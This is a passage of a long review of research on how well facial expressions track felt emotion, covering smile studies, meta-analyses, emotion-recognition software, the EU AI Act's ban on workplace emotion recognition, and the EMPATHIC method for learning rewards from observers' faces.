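| Emotion | Share who made the face | Correlation between people | Correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at a joke, 23% with raised cheeks | .32 to .57 | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | Not reported | .09 to .60 | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | 0 to 8% made the full face | −.03 to .24 | .46 |
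| Disgust | Up to 37% made part of the face | Below .20 to .55 | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | Not reported | Not significant to .45 | .10 to .40, but .74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% | −.06 to .35 | .19 |
| Fear | None made the full face, 18% made part of it | Not significant | .06 to .11 |

The evidence on sadness, anger and fear is thin. The 4% figure for anger comes from a single study in which second-graders lost a game and a prize to someone who was cheating.

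### Why amusement is different

Amusement comes with its predicted face much more often than the other emotions do. One unexpected funny event made 90% of participants smile or laugh, and a clowning experimenter got a Duchenne smile from every participant. The contrast between emotions was similar among students using MetaTutor, a computer tutoring system. Facial-recognition software agreed with the students' own reports 84% of the time for happiness but only 7% for surprise, according to *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*.

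Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that amusement may stand out because most humour is social. Even someone reading a cartoon alone is responding to another person's attempt to be funny. If that is why she smiles, the best evidence for the readout view may also be evidence that smiles are social. But it is equally possible that amusement is more closely connected to the face than other emotions are.

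In several of these studies, participants rated how funny the jokes or cartoons were, which is an evaluation rather than a feeling. The within-person correlations between those ratings and smiling were .56 to .71, compared with .60 to .73 in studies that asked people how amused they felt. So smiles seem to track people's opinions of a joke about as well as they track amusement. We can't separate the two here, because people are usually amused by the jokes they think are funny.

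Other pleasures don't show on the face nearly as well as amusement does. In one study, the average correlation between how pleasant people rated photographs and activity in their smiling muscle was .36 for women and .04 for men. In another, it was about .30 for women and men together. The correlation was about .20 for pleasant and unpleasant sounds and about .10 for words.

### Thirteen in a hundred

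Durán and Fernández-Dols combined the results of many such studies in three meta-analyses in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), using a method that allows the true figure to differ from study to study. They had published an earlier research synthesis on the subject with Reisenzein in 2017.

When Durán and Fernández-Dols included only studies that used FACS to look for the full expression, the average rate of co-occurrence was .13, or about 13 people in 100. When they added partial expressions and other coding systems, the rate rose to .23. The average correlation between the intensity of a reported emotion and the intensity of its predicted expression was .30. Coherence was highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

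Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). By their reckoning, the association was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology and exceeded 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in personality and social psychology. They also argued that it would have been stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had made different choices about which studies to include. The main analyses of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person across several events.

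Both objections are reasonable. Ekman counts amusement as a form of happiness, so a test of his theory shouldn't leave out its most successful case. And if Reisenzein and colleagues are right, the studies that followed individuals are the most informative.

But including these studies would help the readout view less for anger and fear, for which the within-person correlations in the table are .19 or lower. Averaging amusement with other kinds of happiness would also understate how well smiles indicate amusement and overstate how well they indicate that someone likes a photograph.

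### The same number, judged by different standards

A correlation of .30 is also within the range of .25 to .40 that Cordaro and colleagues, who defend the readout view, gave in 2015, so the two sides agree fairly well about the size of the link. Much of their disagreement is about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues call an association reliable if it is clearly there and of a respectable size. Durán and Fernández-Dols seem to require that an emotion produce its face often enough for other people to count on it.

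If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, the correlation of .30 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who reports the stronger feeling will also show the stronger expression about 60% of the time. If feelings and expressions were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. For a correlation of .70, which is close to the best results for amusement, it is about 75%.

Compared with other effects in social psychology, the correlation of .30 is large enough to be worth studying, but it is too weak to make a face a reliable guide to what someone feels. An oven thermometer whose readings had a correlation of .30 with the actual temperature would be too inaccurate to cook with.

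*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post, similarly argues that both sides of the wider dispute can claim to be right if one has to show only that the correlation between situations and faces is above zero, and the other only that it is below perfect. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review that cites both sides of the exchange, describes general agreement that some faces accompany particular emotions more often than chance, and calls the relationship "weak and variable".

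### Reliability and specificity

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) proposed a stricter standard for inferring emotions from faces. The link between a face and an emotion must be reliable, meaning that people usually make the face when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise. If most angry people scowl but so do most people doing long division, scowling is a reliable but unspecific sign of anger.

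A sign can also be good evidence of a condition even if few people with the condition show it. Suppose a rash appears in 13% of people with some disease and in almost nobody else. A doctor who sees the rash has good evidence of the disease, but if she doesn't see it, she has learned very little.

Full expressions might work like the rash, often absent but specific when they appear. The 13% figure shows that they have poor reliability, but it doesn't measure their specificity, because it counts only people in whom researchers had induced the emotion. The full fear face involves so many movements that people probably rarely make it by accident. But actors, parents telling stories and people describing a bad day at work can make it on purpose.

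Smiles have a more obvious problem with specificity. In the experiment reported in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people spoke to a partner on a video call under conditions meant to make them joyful, angry or sad. They reported feeling mostly as intended, but neither facial anger nor facial sadness differed significantly across the three conditions. Facial joy was lowest in the sadness condition but didn't differ significantly between the joy and anger conditions. This doesn't prove that angry speakers smiled as much as joyful ones, but an observer relying on smiles would have had trouble telling them apart.

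Some researchers who build emotion-recognition software now label feelings and faces separately. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025) introduces a dataset in which the labels for felt emotion are based partly on participants' ratings of their own emotions, while experts label the recordings of their faces. Users of the dataset can check how often the two sets of labels disagree. A program could match every expert label and still be wrong about how people felt.

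### Were the emotions too weak?

In Ekman's theory, the predicted expression may be absent because the emotion was too weak to produce it or because the person suppressed it. Defenders of the theory have also blamed the studies' methods.

The first explanation is plausible for many experiments. Researchers can't ethically terrify people in a laboratory, and an unpleasant photograph may cause little emotion. Some evidence also suggests that intensity matters. Among the spider phobics, 33% of the highly distressed showed part of the fear face, compared with 6% of the mildly distressed. In the MetaTutor research, agreement between measures of emotion was more than 10% higher for feelings that students rated 5 out of 5 than for those they rated 3 or 4.

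Even so, two-thirds of the highly distressed phobics showed no part of the fear face. Reisenzein and colleagues also point out that if the emotions were merely weak, electrodes should reveal the missing expressions, because they can detect muscle activity too faint to see. Studies that used electrodes generally found lower coherence, though probably because electrodes also pick up activity unrelated to the predicted expression. In direct tests, coherence increased with the strength of the feeling for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness.

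A defender of the readout view could reply that emotions other than amusement have to be very strong before they show on the face. If so, most everyday anger, fear and disgust would be invisible, and people could seldom detect these emotions from faces at work or in a shop.

### Did people hide them?

If people suppress expressions in company, their expressions should match their feelings more closely when they are alone. Lee and Wagner (2002) found a small difference in this direction. The correlation between happiness and happy expressions was .42 for people who were alone and .31 for people with someone else.

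But the match between emotion and face is also often weak in experiments on people who are alone. Company makes no difference to expressions of surprise and usually increases smiling at something funny. For disgust and sadness, its effect varies from study to study. Kappas accepts that display rules matter, but says they can't fully explain why feelings, faces and bodily responses agree so poorly.

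A recent comparison, *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, reports more significant links between the emotion in people's words and their facial movements in conversations than in monologues to a camera, which is the opposite of what suppression predicts. Perhaps people coordinate their words and faces better when a partner is responding to them. But the conversations also contained more words and provided more data, which makes it easier to detect links that exist in both situations.

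### Do partial expressions count?

Durán and Fernández-Dols found that felt emotions came with their predicted faces at a rate of .13, or .23 when they included partial expressions. Some of those partial expressions must have been real signs of emotion. It seems too strict, for example, to exclude a woman who wrinkles her nose at a bad smell because she doesn't also raise her upper lip.

Partial expressions, however, are less specific to one emotion than full ones. In sad, angry and frightened people alike, the component researchers see most often is AU4, the lowered brow. Miener found that it was also the most common facial reaction to disgusting things such as live mealworms and a dead cockroach, although it isn't part of the predicted disgust face. Some surprising events produce it as often as they produce any part of the surprise face.

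Results can change a great deal depending on which facial movements researchers count. Lumley and Melamed showed people a surgery film and counted a lowered brow as a sign of disgust. By that definition, 79% of blood phobics and 67% of a comparison group looked disgusted. In studies that used the usual definition, no more than 37% did.

Reisenzein and colleagues think people may lower their brows because of something these emotions share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a frustrated goal or mental effort. If so, a lowered brow could still be a sign that something is wrong, or just that the person is thinking hard.

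### Did researchers measure at the wrong moment?

Researchers could miss a strong link between emotion and facial expression if viewers give only one rating at the end of a film. For example, a film may contain ten seconds of disgust in five minutes of boredom. Comparing a single rating with viewers' expressions across the whole film could hide the link at the disgusting moment. Some recent studies still work roughly this way. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse the faces of 148 Korean adults watching clips, but asked them to rate their emotions only afterward.

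Rosenberg and Ekman (1994) tried to solve this problem by asking people to recall what they had felt at particular points in two disgusting films, then checking their faces at those points. Across all the emotions people reported, the matching expression appeared about half the time. That is much higher than 13%, but the figure for disgust alone was probably lower than half.

Mauss and colleagues (2005) had participants continuously rate their feelings during films, and observers continuously rated the participants' faces. The average within-person correlation between the two ratings was .73 for amusement and .74 for sadness. The sadness result is the strongest evidence in the review that feelings and faces match more closely when their timing is measured more precisely.

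The sad film showed a woman crying, so some viewers may have been copying her face. The observers also judged how sad the viewers looked instead of coding particular facial movements, so other cues, such as a lowered head, may have influenced their judgments. A much better test would use a sad film with no sad faces and code the viewers' facial movements with FACS.

Uncertainty about when the emotion occurred can't explain all the low results either. In many surprise experiments, the researchers knew to the second when the surprising event happened, and most people still didn't show the predicted expression.

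### How much could measurement error hide?

Ratings and facial codes both contain errors, which make the correlation between them weaker than the real link. Suppose only a third of the variation in each measure reflects real differences between people, and the rest is random error. Even a perfect link between feeling and face would then produce a correlation of about .33, so the pooled correlation of .30 could reflect an almost perfect readout.

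The amusement studies suggest that the measures aren't that bad. A correlation of .70 requires real differences to account for at least about 70% of the variation in the two measures. If the measures were equally good for the other emotions, correcting for error would raise .30 only to about .43. This calculation is rough, because the amusement figure comes from following individuals and the .30 mostly from comparing people. People may also be better at rating their amusement than their anger. But measurement error alone could reconcile the .30 with the simple readout view only if it were far worse for the other emotions than for amusement.

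### What low coherence can't tell us

Patterson and colleagues cite the low meta-analytic figures as evidence against the readout view. They suggest that the link seems stronger in everyday life than it is because we rarely check our guesses about other people's faces. We may never learn that someone who smiled felt humiliated, or that someone in tears had just heard that her cancer was in remission.

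They may well be right, but low coherence doesn't show that people use their faces to influence others. A correlation between feelings and faces contains no information about who was watching or what they did next. If someone lowers her brow because she is concentrating, the movement will be a poor guide to anger whether or not it affects other people.

*Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* suggests another explanation, that a weak link between feeling and face may help some older people cope with their emotions. Low coherence would then benefit the person even if nobody else responded to her face. Reisenzein and colleagues consider several rivals to Ekman's theory, including Fridlund's, and conclude that none explains the full pattern of results.

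Reisenzein and colleagues also describe a way to keep part of the readout view. An undisguised emotion may produce its face only when another condition, which they call factor X, is present. For smiling, factor X might be having someone to smile at. Such a theory would be consistent with much of Fridlund's evidence and still include emotion as one of the causes.

If a felt emotion produces its predicted face only when some further condition is met, that condition would have to be something other than company for surprise, since company doesn't bring out the surprise face. Researchers have tried making surprising events more complex, longer, more novel, more relevant to people's goals, and too large to take in at a glance, but none of these was the missing condition.

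## Smiles of frustrated users and what a face says about satisfaction

Studies of coherence start with an emotion and count how often the predicted facial expression appears. A company that wants to infer customer satisfaction from smiles has to reason in the other direction. This is hard because people smile quite often when they are annoyed with a computer.

### A web form designed to fail

For *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 graduate students at MIT to test a web form. Each student sat alone in a room with a camera. The screen showed a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, and a large timer counted the seconds.

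The form rejected the students' first attempt because of the date format, which the researchers had deliberately left unexplained. It rejected the second because the "About Me" section was shorter than 500 characters. Then the students had to solve a series of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out software. The researchers had chosen nearly impossible ones, and the form rejected every answer whether or not it was correct. Finally, the students had to look at the camera and explain why, unlike most people, they hadn't finished in two minutes.

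About 90% of them smiled while giving this explanation, although they rated themselves as significantly frustrated. Their frustration seems to have been real, because two were so annoyed that they didn't want to tell the camera a funny story afterwards. The researchers had also excluded three students who guessed that the form was meant to provoke them.

In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described one of their most frustrating experiences to an on-screen character. The researchers encouraged them to show frustration in their faces and voices, and about 90% did not smile.

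Hoque and colleagues then trained software to sort clips from both experiments into frustrated, delighted and neutral. The five methods they tried averaged 82% correct on the acted clips but only 42% on the natural ones. Labeling every natural clip neutral would have been 38% correct. So a program that does well on acted emotions may be nearly useless with real users.

The acted clips mostly show what people think frustration looks like. The natural ones are harder to interpret, because Hoque and colleagues give no smiling rate for the neutral questions that the students answered to the same camera. In a pilot study, many people felt awkward when they first had to look at the camera, and some laughed with embarrassment. Perhaps most of the students would have smiled whatever they were talking about. The 90% also counts anyone who smiled at all during a clip of about half a minute, and some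 students opened with a big smile and then hardly smiled again. The experiment therefore shows that people can smile while very frustrated, but not that frustration makes them smile.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students were being polite, that smiling helped them cope, or that they were communicating with an imaginary listener, like the people in Fridlund's experiment who believed a friend was watching the same video elsewhere. Politeness seems likely to me, because the students were telling researchers at their own university what had gone wrong with the researchers' form. A defender of the readout view could agree and say that the smiles masked the students' frustration.

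Or some of them may have been amused. An unreadable CAPTCHA and five error messages in a row can be funny as well as annoying. If so, their smiles showed a real feeling but were still a poor guide to their opinion of the form, since they were amused by how bad it was.

### Shorter and weaker smiles

A frustrated smile might still look different from a delighted one. To find out, Hoque and colleagues used recordings of the students filling in the form and, later, watching a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably. Many students had moved out of the camera's view, which left 34 usable smiles. Ten people who didn't know the experiment's purpose watched these clips without sound and judged whether each person was happy or frustrated.

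| | While filling in the form | While watching the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Number of smiles | 20 | 14 |
| Average length | 7.5 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
| Average strength, from 0 to 100 | 47 | 76 |
| Judged correctly by people | 54% | 84% |
| Judged correctly by the best program | 100% | 91% |

Hoque and colleagues say people judged the frustrated smiles at below chance. They count 59% as chance because 59% of the clips showed frustration, but someone tossing a coin would get only about half of the frustrated smiles right. The judges called 84% of the delighted smiles happy and 46% of the frustrated ones happy, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, and they erred mainly by seeing happiness too readily.

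The best program got about 92% of the clips right overall. It tracked how a smile's strength changed from second to second, and the most useful clue was how steeply the smile rose or fell. Some students' delighted smiles built up gradually to a peak.

The program may not do as well elsewhere. It learned from only 34 clips, and Hoque and colleagues warn that their testing method may give optimistic results. Every frustrated smile came from someone filling in a form and every delighted one from someone watching a video, so the program could have learned to distinguish typing from watching. People who are typing and reading error messages have less opportunity to hold a smile for 14 seconds, whatever they feel. A better test would include people who enjoy filling in a form and people annoyed by a video that keeps freezing.

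### Do the eyes give it away?

Psychologists proposed a simpler way to identify genuine smiles long before this experiment. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded people who watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks, were more common during the pleasant films and went with reports of positive emotion. If this held in general, a company could measure user satisfaction by counting only the smiles with raised cheeks.

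Hoque and colleagues printed eight photographs of four smiling students. Four of the photographs came from frustrating situations, but the paper points out that a person who had learned the Duchenne rule would judge the students delighted in all eight. When 12 people tried to sort the photographs, none got more than half right.

The rule depends on Duchenne smiles being hard to fake. Ekman and two colleagues had estimated that 80% of people couldn't tighten the outer part of the muscle around the eye on purpose. Krumhuber (2007), in *Temporal Aspects of Facial Displays*, tested this with 32 students in Cardiff. She first filmed them looking at jokes, a cartoon and funny clips. Then she showed them dull pictures of objects and asked them to smile so convincingly that someone watching the recording would think they were seeing something funny. The most convincing performer could win £10.

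Duchenne smiles made up 70% of the spontaneous smiles and 83% of the posed ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the rule were right, they should have been common in the first part and rare in the second. Krumhuber later published this work with her supervisor, Antony Manstead, in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?* (2009). According to The Psychologist, a team led by Sarah Gunnery has since found more evidence against the old belief about Duchenne smiles.

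The experiment shows that many people can produce a Duchenne smile when they have a reason to. It is weaker evidence on whether Duchenne smiles go with pleasure when nobody is trying to fake one. Krumhuber did find that students reported more positive emotion with Duchenne smiles than with other smiles (2.8 versus 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7).

I don't think we can rely on that comparison. One of the averages behind it is 0.55, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Krumhuber probably entered a zero for any student who never gave a particular type of smile. Since smiles without raised cheeks were much rarer, the zeros would lower their average regardless of what the students felt. Her finding that Duchenne smiles were stronger has the same problem, because the other smiles averaged 0.97 on a strength scale that also starts at 1.

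### Raised cheeks or just a bigger smile?

Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) provide a better test in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*. They analysed 751 smiles from 136 people who heard a joke, made up a song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and kept a hand in ice water as long as they could. After each task, participants rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt.

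Spice (2021) reports in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* that 90% of the smiles that came with some positive emotion were Duchenne smiles, but so were 80% of the smiles that came with none. Someone who took every Duchenne smile as a sign of pleasure would often be wrong about people singing badly or holding a hand in ice water.

Girard and his colleagues think that raised cheeks are mostly a by-product of smiling hard. If you pull your lip corners further up in front of a mirror, you will probably see your cheeks rise and your eyes narrow, even if you aren't enjoying yourself. In an earlier version of the study, Girard, Shandar and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of .64 between the strength of the lip-corner pull and the strength of the cheek raise.

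They then asked how well each movement predicted amusement. When they ignored the strength of the smile, an increase of one standard deviation in cheek raising was associated with 0.22 standard deviations more amusement. When they compared smiles with equally strong lip movements, the figure fell to 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The strength of the lip movement was a better predictor, at 0.25. Among strong smiles, higher cheeks did seem to go with somewhat more amusement, so the eyes may still provide some information.

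Smile strength doesn't help much in judging an individual's amusement either. It correlated with amusement at .28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. When we combine the published correlations, adding cheek movement leaves that figure at about 8%.

The link may be stronger than it looks in this study, because participants gave a single rating for each task even though some smiled more than once during it. Someone might laugh at the joke and then smile politely at the person who told it, and both would get the same amusement rating.

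Sheldon and colleagues still defend the Duchenne smile in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* (2021), arguing that it evolved to show others that a person is generally happy, and that unhappy people find it difficult to produce. Krumhuber and Kappas reply in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* (2022) that the studies cited for this are mostly inconclusive, irrelevant or misread. They add that no single article would support the idea that Duchenne smiles "function solely as indicators of felt positive affect". That standard is too strict, because a signal can be honest most of the time without having only one function. The 80% figure is the stronger objection, because it means a Duchenne smile can do very little to distinguish happy people from unhappy ones.

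Krumhuber and Kappas would rather study how Duchenne smiles affect the people who see them, where the results are clearer. When Girard and his colleagues showed videos of the smiles to new participants, the participants tended to attribute more positive emotion to people who gave Duchenne smiles. A waiter may well think that a diner with crinkled eyes enjoyed the meal, and treat him accordingly, whether or not the diner enjoyed it.

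### What one smile adds

A company trying to judge a user from a smile is in much the same position as the waiter who asked about the meal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the people who use a website are satisfied. Of the satisfied users, 60% smile when they finish, and so do 50% of the dissatisfied ones. Among 1,000 users, this gives:

| | Smile | Don't smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
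| Satisfied | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

Of the 570 users who smile, 420 are satisfied, which is about 74%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(satisfied, given a smile) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.42 / 0.57 ≈ 0.74

Without seeing a user's face, the company could be 70% confident that the user was satisfied. Seeing a smile would raise this to 74%, and seeing no smile would lower it to 65%.

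Sorting users by whether they smile can even be less accurate than ignoring their faces. If the company marks everyone who smiles as satisfied and everyone else as dissatisfied, it will correctly classify 420 of the users who smile and 150 of those who don't, or 57% of all users. If it marks everyone as satisfied, it will correctly classify 70%.

The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two smiling rates, here 60 to 50. For Duchenne smiles in the study by Girard and his colleagues, the ratio is 90 to 80, which makes them slightly less informative. Suppose that 70% of smiles come with positive emotion. A Duchenne smile would raise the probability of positive emotion only to 72%. A smile without the Duchenne eye movement would lower it to 54%, so the movement's absence is more informative than its presence. But with these rates, only 13% of smiles would lack it.

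### Taking the numbers to a polite place

A company could measure how often satisfied and dissatisfied users smile by asking some of them whether they are satisfied and checking their faces. But these rates change with the setting, as they did when the bowlers turned to their friends.

Suppose the company measures the rates among people using its website alone at home, then installs the same software at a service counter. In both places, 70% of customers are satisfied, but at the counter nearly everyone smiles at the staff member. These numbers are also invented.

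| | Alone at home | At the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers who smile | 40% | 90% |
| Dissatisfied customers who smile | 10% | 85% |
| Chance that someone who smiles is satisfied | 90% | 71% |
| Chance that someone who doesn't smile is satisfied | 61% | 61% |

At home, a smile is good evidence of satisfaction. The software will therefore report a 90% chance that a smiling customer at the counter is satisfied, when the true figure is 71%. It will make this mistake for the 88.5% of counter customers who smile. If the company averages the software's estimates for all customers at the counter, it will conclude that 87% of them are satisfied. Managers may congratulate the counter staff on raising satisfaction from 70% to 87%, although customers like the service no better than before.

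The company could measure the rates again at the counter. That would correct the 90% to 71%, but the company would then learn almost nothing from a smile, since 70% of all its customers are satisfied. It would also have to measure the rates again whenever something affected how polite people were, such as a new manager standing behind the desk.

### Many faces can tell more than one

Faces can still be related to how things turn out for people. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, describe a dice game in which players learned from an android's expression whether they had won. Players smiled more when they won, whether they learned it from a teammate's smile or an opponent's frown. Such a difference shows up in the average over many people and throws, even if it is too small to reveal whether a particular player has just won.

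Advertisers can use such averages. McDuff, one of the researchers behind the failing web form, later co-wrote *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015), a large study of people who watched advertisements in front of webcams. Software coded their faces frame by frame. Most viewers' faces showed little most of the time, but the researchers could use the combined responses to predict which advertisements people would like.

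Averaging works because much of what makes a single face hard to read varies from viewer to viewer. One viewer smiles a lot by temperament, another is tired, and a third has just read a funny message. Over thousands of viewers, these differences largely cancel out, leaving mostly the effect of the advertisement.

The website example shows how many faces this can require. Suppose the company tests two versions of its form. The first satisfies 70% of users and the second 50%, and satisfied and dissatisfied users smile 60% and 50% of the time, as before. Then 57% of people will smile at the first version and 55% at the second. If the company tests each version on 100 people, the better form will get more smiles about 58 times in 100. With 5,000 people for each version, it will do so about 98 times in 100, but the company still couldn't tell which users were satisfied.

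Averaging can't remove an error that affects everyone in the same way. If the company tests one version on people at home and the other on people sitting beside a member of staff, the second will probably get more smiles, and adding another 5,000 people won't remove that difference. Advertising studies largely avoid this problem when everyone watches in similar circumstances. Smiles are also more useful in these studies because many advertisements are meant to be funny, and amusement shows on the face more reliably than other emotions do. I expect smiles to be a worse guide to whether people like an advertisement for a hospice.

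A company can usually learn more about how a particular customer feels by asking than by reading the customer's face. People may be polite in their answers too, but the MIT students said on camera what was wrong with the form while they were smiling.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the use of AI in workplaces and education to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as recordings of faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

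A recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, gives the reasons. It cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The main shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Reliability and specificity are the standards that Barrett and her colleagues proposed in 2019, and the service counter is an example of limited generalisability.

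Another recital distinguishes facial movements from their interpretation, much as FACS does. Under the Act, software that only detects a smile or a frown isn't recognising emotions, but it is if someone uses the result to infer what the person feels. The recital lists satisfaction as an emotion, so an employer who counts how often staff smile may be within the law as long as he doesn't use the count to measure their satisfaction.

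The ban doesn't extend to customers. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a call centre, which may not use software to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't stop it from tracking callers' anger, although the Act places other duties on such systems. The scientific objections apply to callers as much as to staff, but the recital singles out work and education because of the imbalance of power. An employee whose face the software misreads could lose a promotion, and a pupil could get a bad report.

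## EMPATHIC: learning what a person wants from facial action units

Some engineers want to use facial expressions to correct a machine rather than to infer what people feel. If someone scowls every time a robot vacuum hits a table leg, its software might learn to steer around table legs. It could do this without identifying whether the scowl expresses anger, as long as scowls follow collisions more often than they follow successful cleaning.

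### Rewards, policies and hidden wishes

Such machines use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that rates what just happened. The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In a video game, the programmers can use the score as the reward. A household robot has no such score, so its owner has to convey what she wants by demonstrating the task, pressing buttons or answering questions.

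Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, proposed using the reactions people give anyway. They call these reactions implicit feedback, meaning expressions, gestures and tones of voice that people don't intend as instructions. They expect it to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching, but it takes the person no effort.

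In EMPATHIC's learning problem, the person has a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a value, which the program can't observe. The program can observe the situation, its own actions and the person's reactions, and the chance of any particular reaction depends partly on the hidden values. It has to find the policy that produces the most reward according to those values. Engineers have long worked on robots that can't see everything around them, but here the missing information is what the person wants, even if the robot can see the whole room.

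EMPATHIC has two stages. Researchers first record people whose wishes they already know and train a network to link those people's reactions to outcomes. They then use the network with people whose wishes the program hasn't been given.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

The first stage depends on knowing what the observers want, so Cui and colleagues tied the observers' pay to the taxi's earnings. They recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. After each session, the researchers added or removed chips according to the taxi's earnings, and at the end the observer exchanged the chips for a gift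 card.

The researchers programmed the taxi to drive badly. At the start, and each time it ran into an object, it randomly selected whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It also had a 10% chance of selecting again at every step, because the researchers thought sudden changes of plan might provoke more reactions. The observers therefore saw plenty of gains and losses, which is an advantage over the judo studies, where everyone filmed had just won.

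Observers had driven a taxi for one practice session, so they understood the game. They then watched in an isolated room. The researchers said they were recording the observers' reactions for research, but did not say that a program might learn from them.

### Six researchers try to read the faces

Before training a network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched one shortened session from each observer, with the observer's face shown next to the game. Colored masks hid which objects were passengers, roadblocks and cars, so the researchers had to rank the three types by value using the observer's face.

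EMPATHIC scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Three objects make three pairs, and tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. If only one pair is in the wrong order, tau is 1/3.

The six researchers averaged 0.209, meaning they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.569 (78% of pairs) and the worst scored −0.176 (41%, below chance). With six people taking the test, one may do well by luck, so the researchers lowered the threshold for statistical significance from the usual 0.05 to about 0.008. Only the best scorer passed it. The faces evidently contained some information about the outcomes, but most of the people who designed the experiment couldn't reliably extract it.

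Two of the researchers also labeled smiles, pouts, raised brows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls in the videos, without seeing what the taxi was doing. Frowns tended to follow losses, and nods tended to follow gains. Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but were not strongly associated with either. This fits the smiles of the MIT students whose web form kept failing, and it would be a problem for any system that treats a smile as approval. The gestures also differed little between $1 and $5 losses.

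### From action units to a reward

The network took measurements of the face as input. A free program called OpenFace 2.0 processed the video at 30 frames a second. For each frame, it estimated which of 18 action units were present, how strong most of them were, and the position and angle of the head. Cui and colleagues merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, so that brief movements wouldn't be averaged out. They analysed changes in head position separately to detect nods and shakes.

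The network took in 13 of these merged frames, from the moment the taxi ran into something until shortly afterwards, and calculated the probabilities that the reward was +6, −1 or −5. During training, the researchers penalised it for choosing the wrong reward, with an extra penalty for mistaking a gain for a loss. They also trained it to predict the gestures they had marked by hand, which improved its performance.

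The network never assigned an emotion to a face. It also received no information about the game, so in principle it could work with a different task.

One face is weak evidence, so the program combined many of them with Bayes' rule. It knew that one kind of object was worth +6, one −1 and one −5, but not which was which. That leaves six possible assignments. If *m* is one of these assignments, *q* the reward event and *x* the observer's reaction, the update is:

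P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) × P(*m*)

P(*m*) is the probability of the assignment before the event. P(*q* | *x*, *m*) is the network's probability for the reward that the object would carry if *m* were true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program multiplies the two numbers for each assignment and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that a reaction on its own favors no assignment, so a frown is evidence about roadblocks only when it is paired with what the taxi has just hit.

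Here is an example with made-up network outputs. The taxi hits a parked car, and from the observer's face the network assigns a 50% probability to a reward of −5, 30% to −1 and 20% to +6. Then the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network assigns 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the crash | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
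| +6 | −1 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

After two ambiguous faces, the probability of the correct assignment, shown in the first row, rises from 17% to 35%. With more events it can become high, even though no single face provides much evidence.

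The method can also reach a wrong answer with high confidence, because it treats each reaction as independent evidence even though one person's reactions have a lot in common. If an observer always grins at crashes and the network gives 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5 each time, then after five crashes the program will assign a 92% probability to parked cars being worth +6. More reactions like these from the same person would push that probability even higher.

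### How well it worked

Cui and colleagues tested the network on one session from each of the 17 observers, which they had kept out of the training data. The network ranked the objects in these sessions significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Without the hand-marked gestures, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.02). The network had trained on other sessions from the same 17 people, so it may have learned some of their personal habits.

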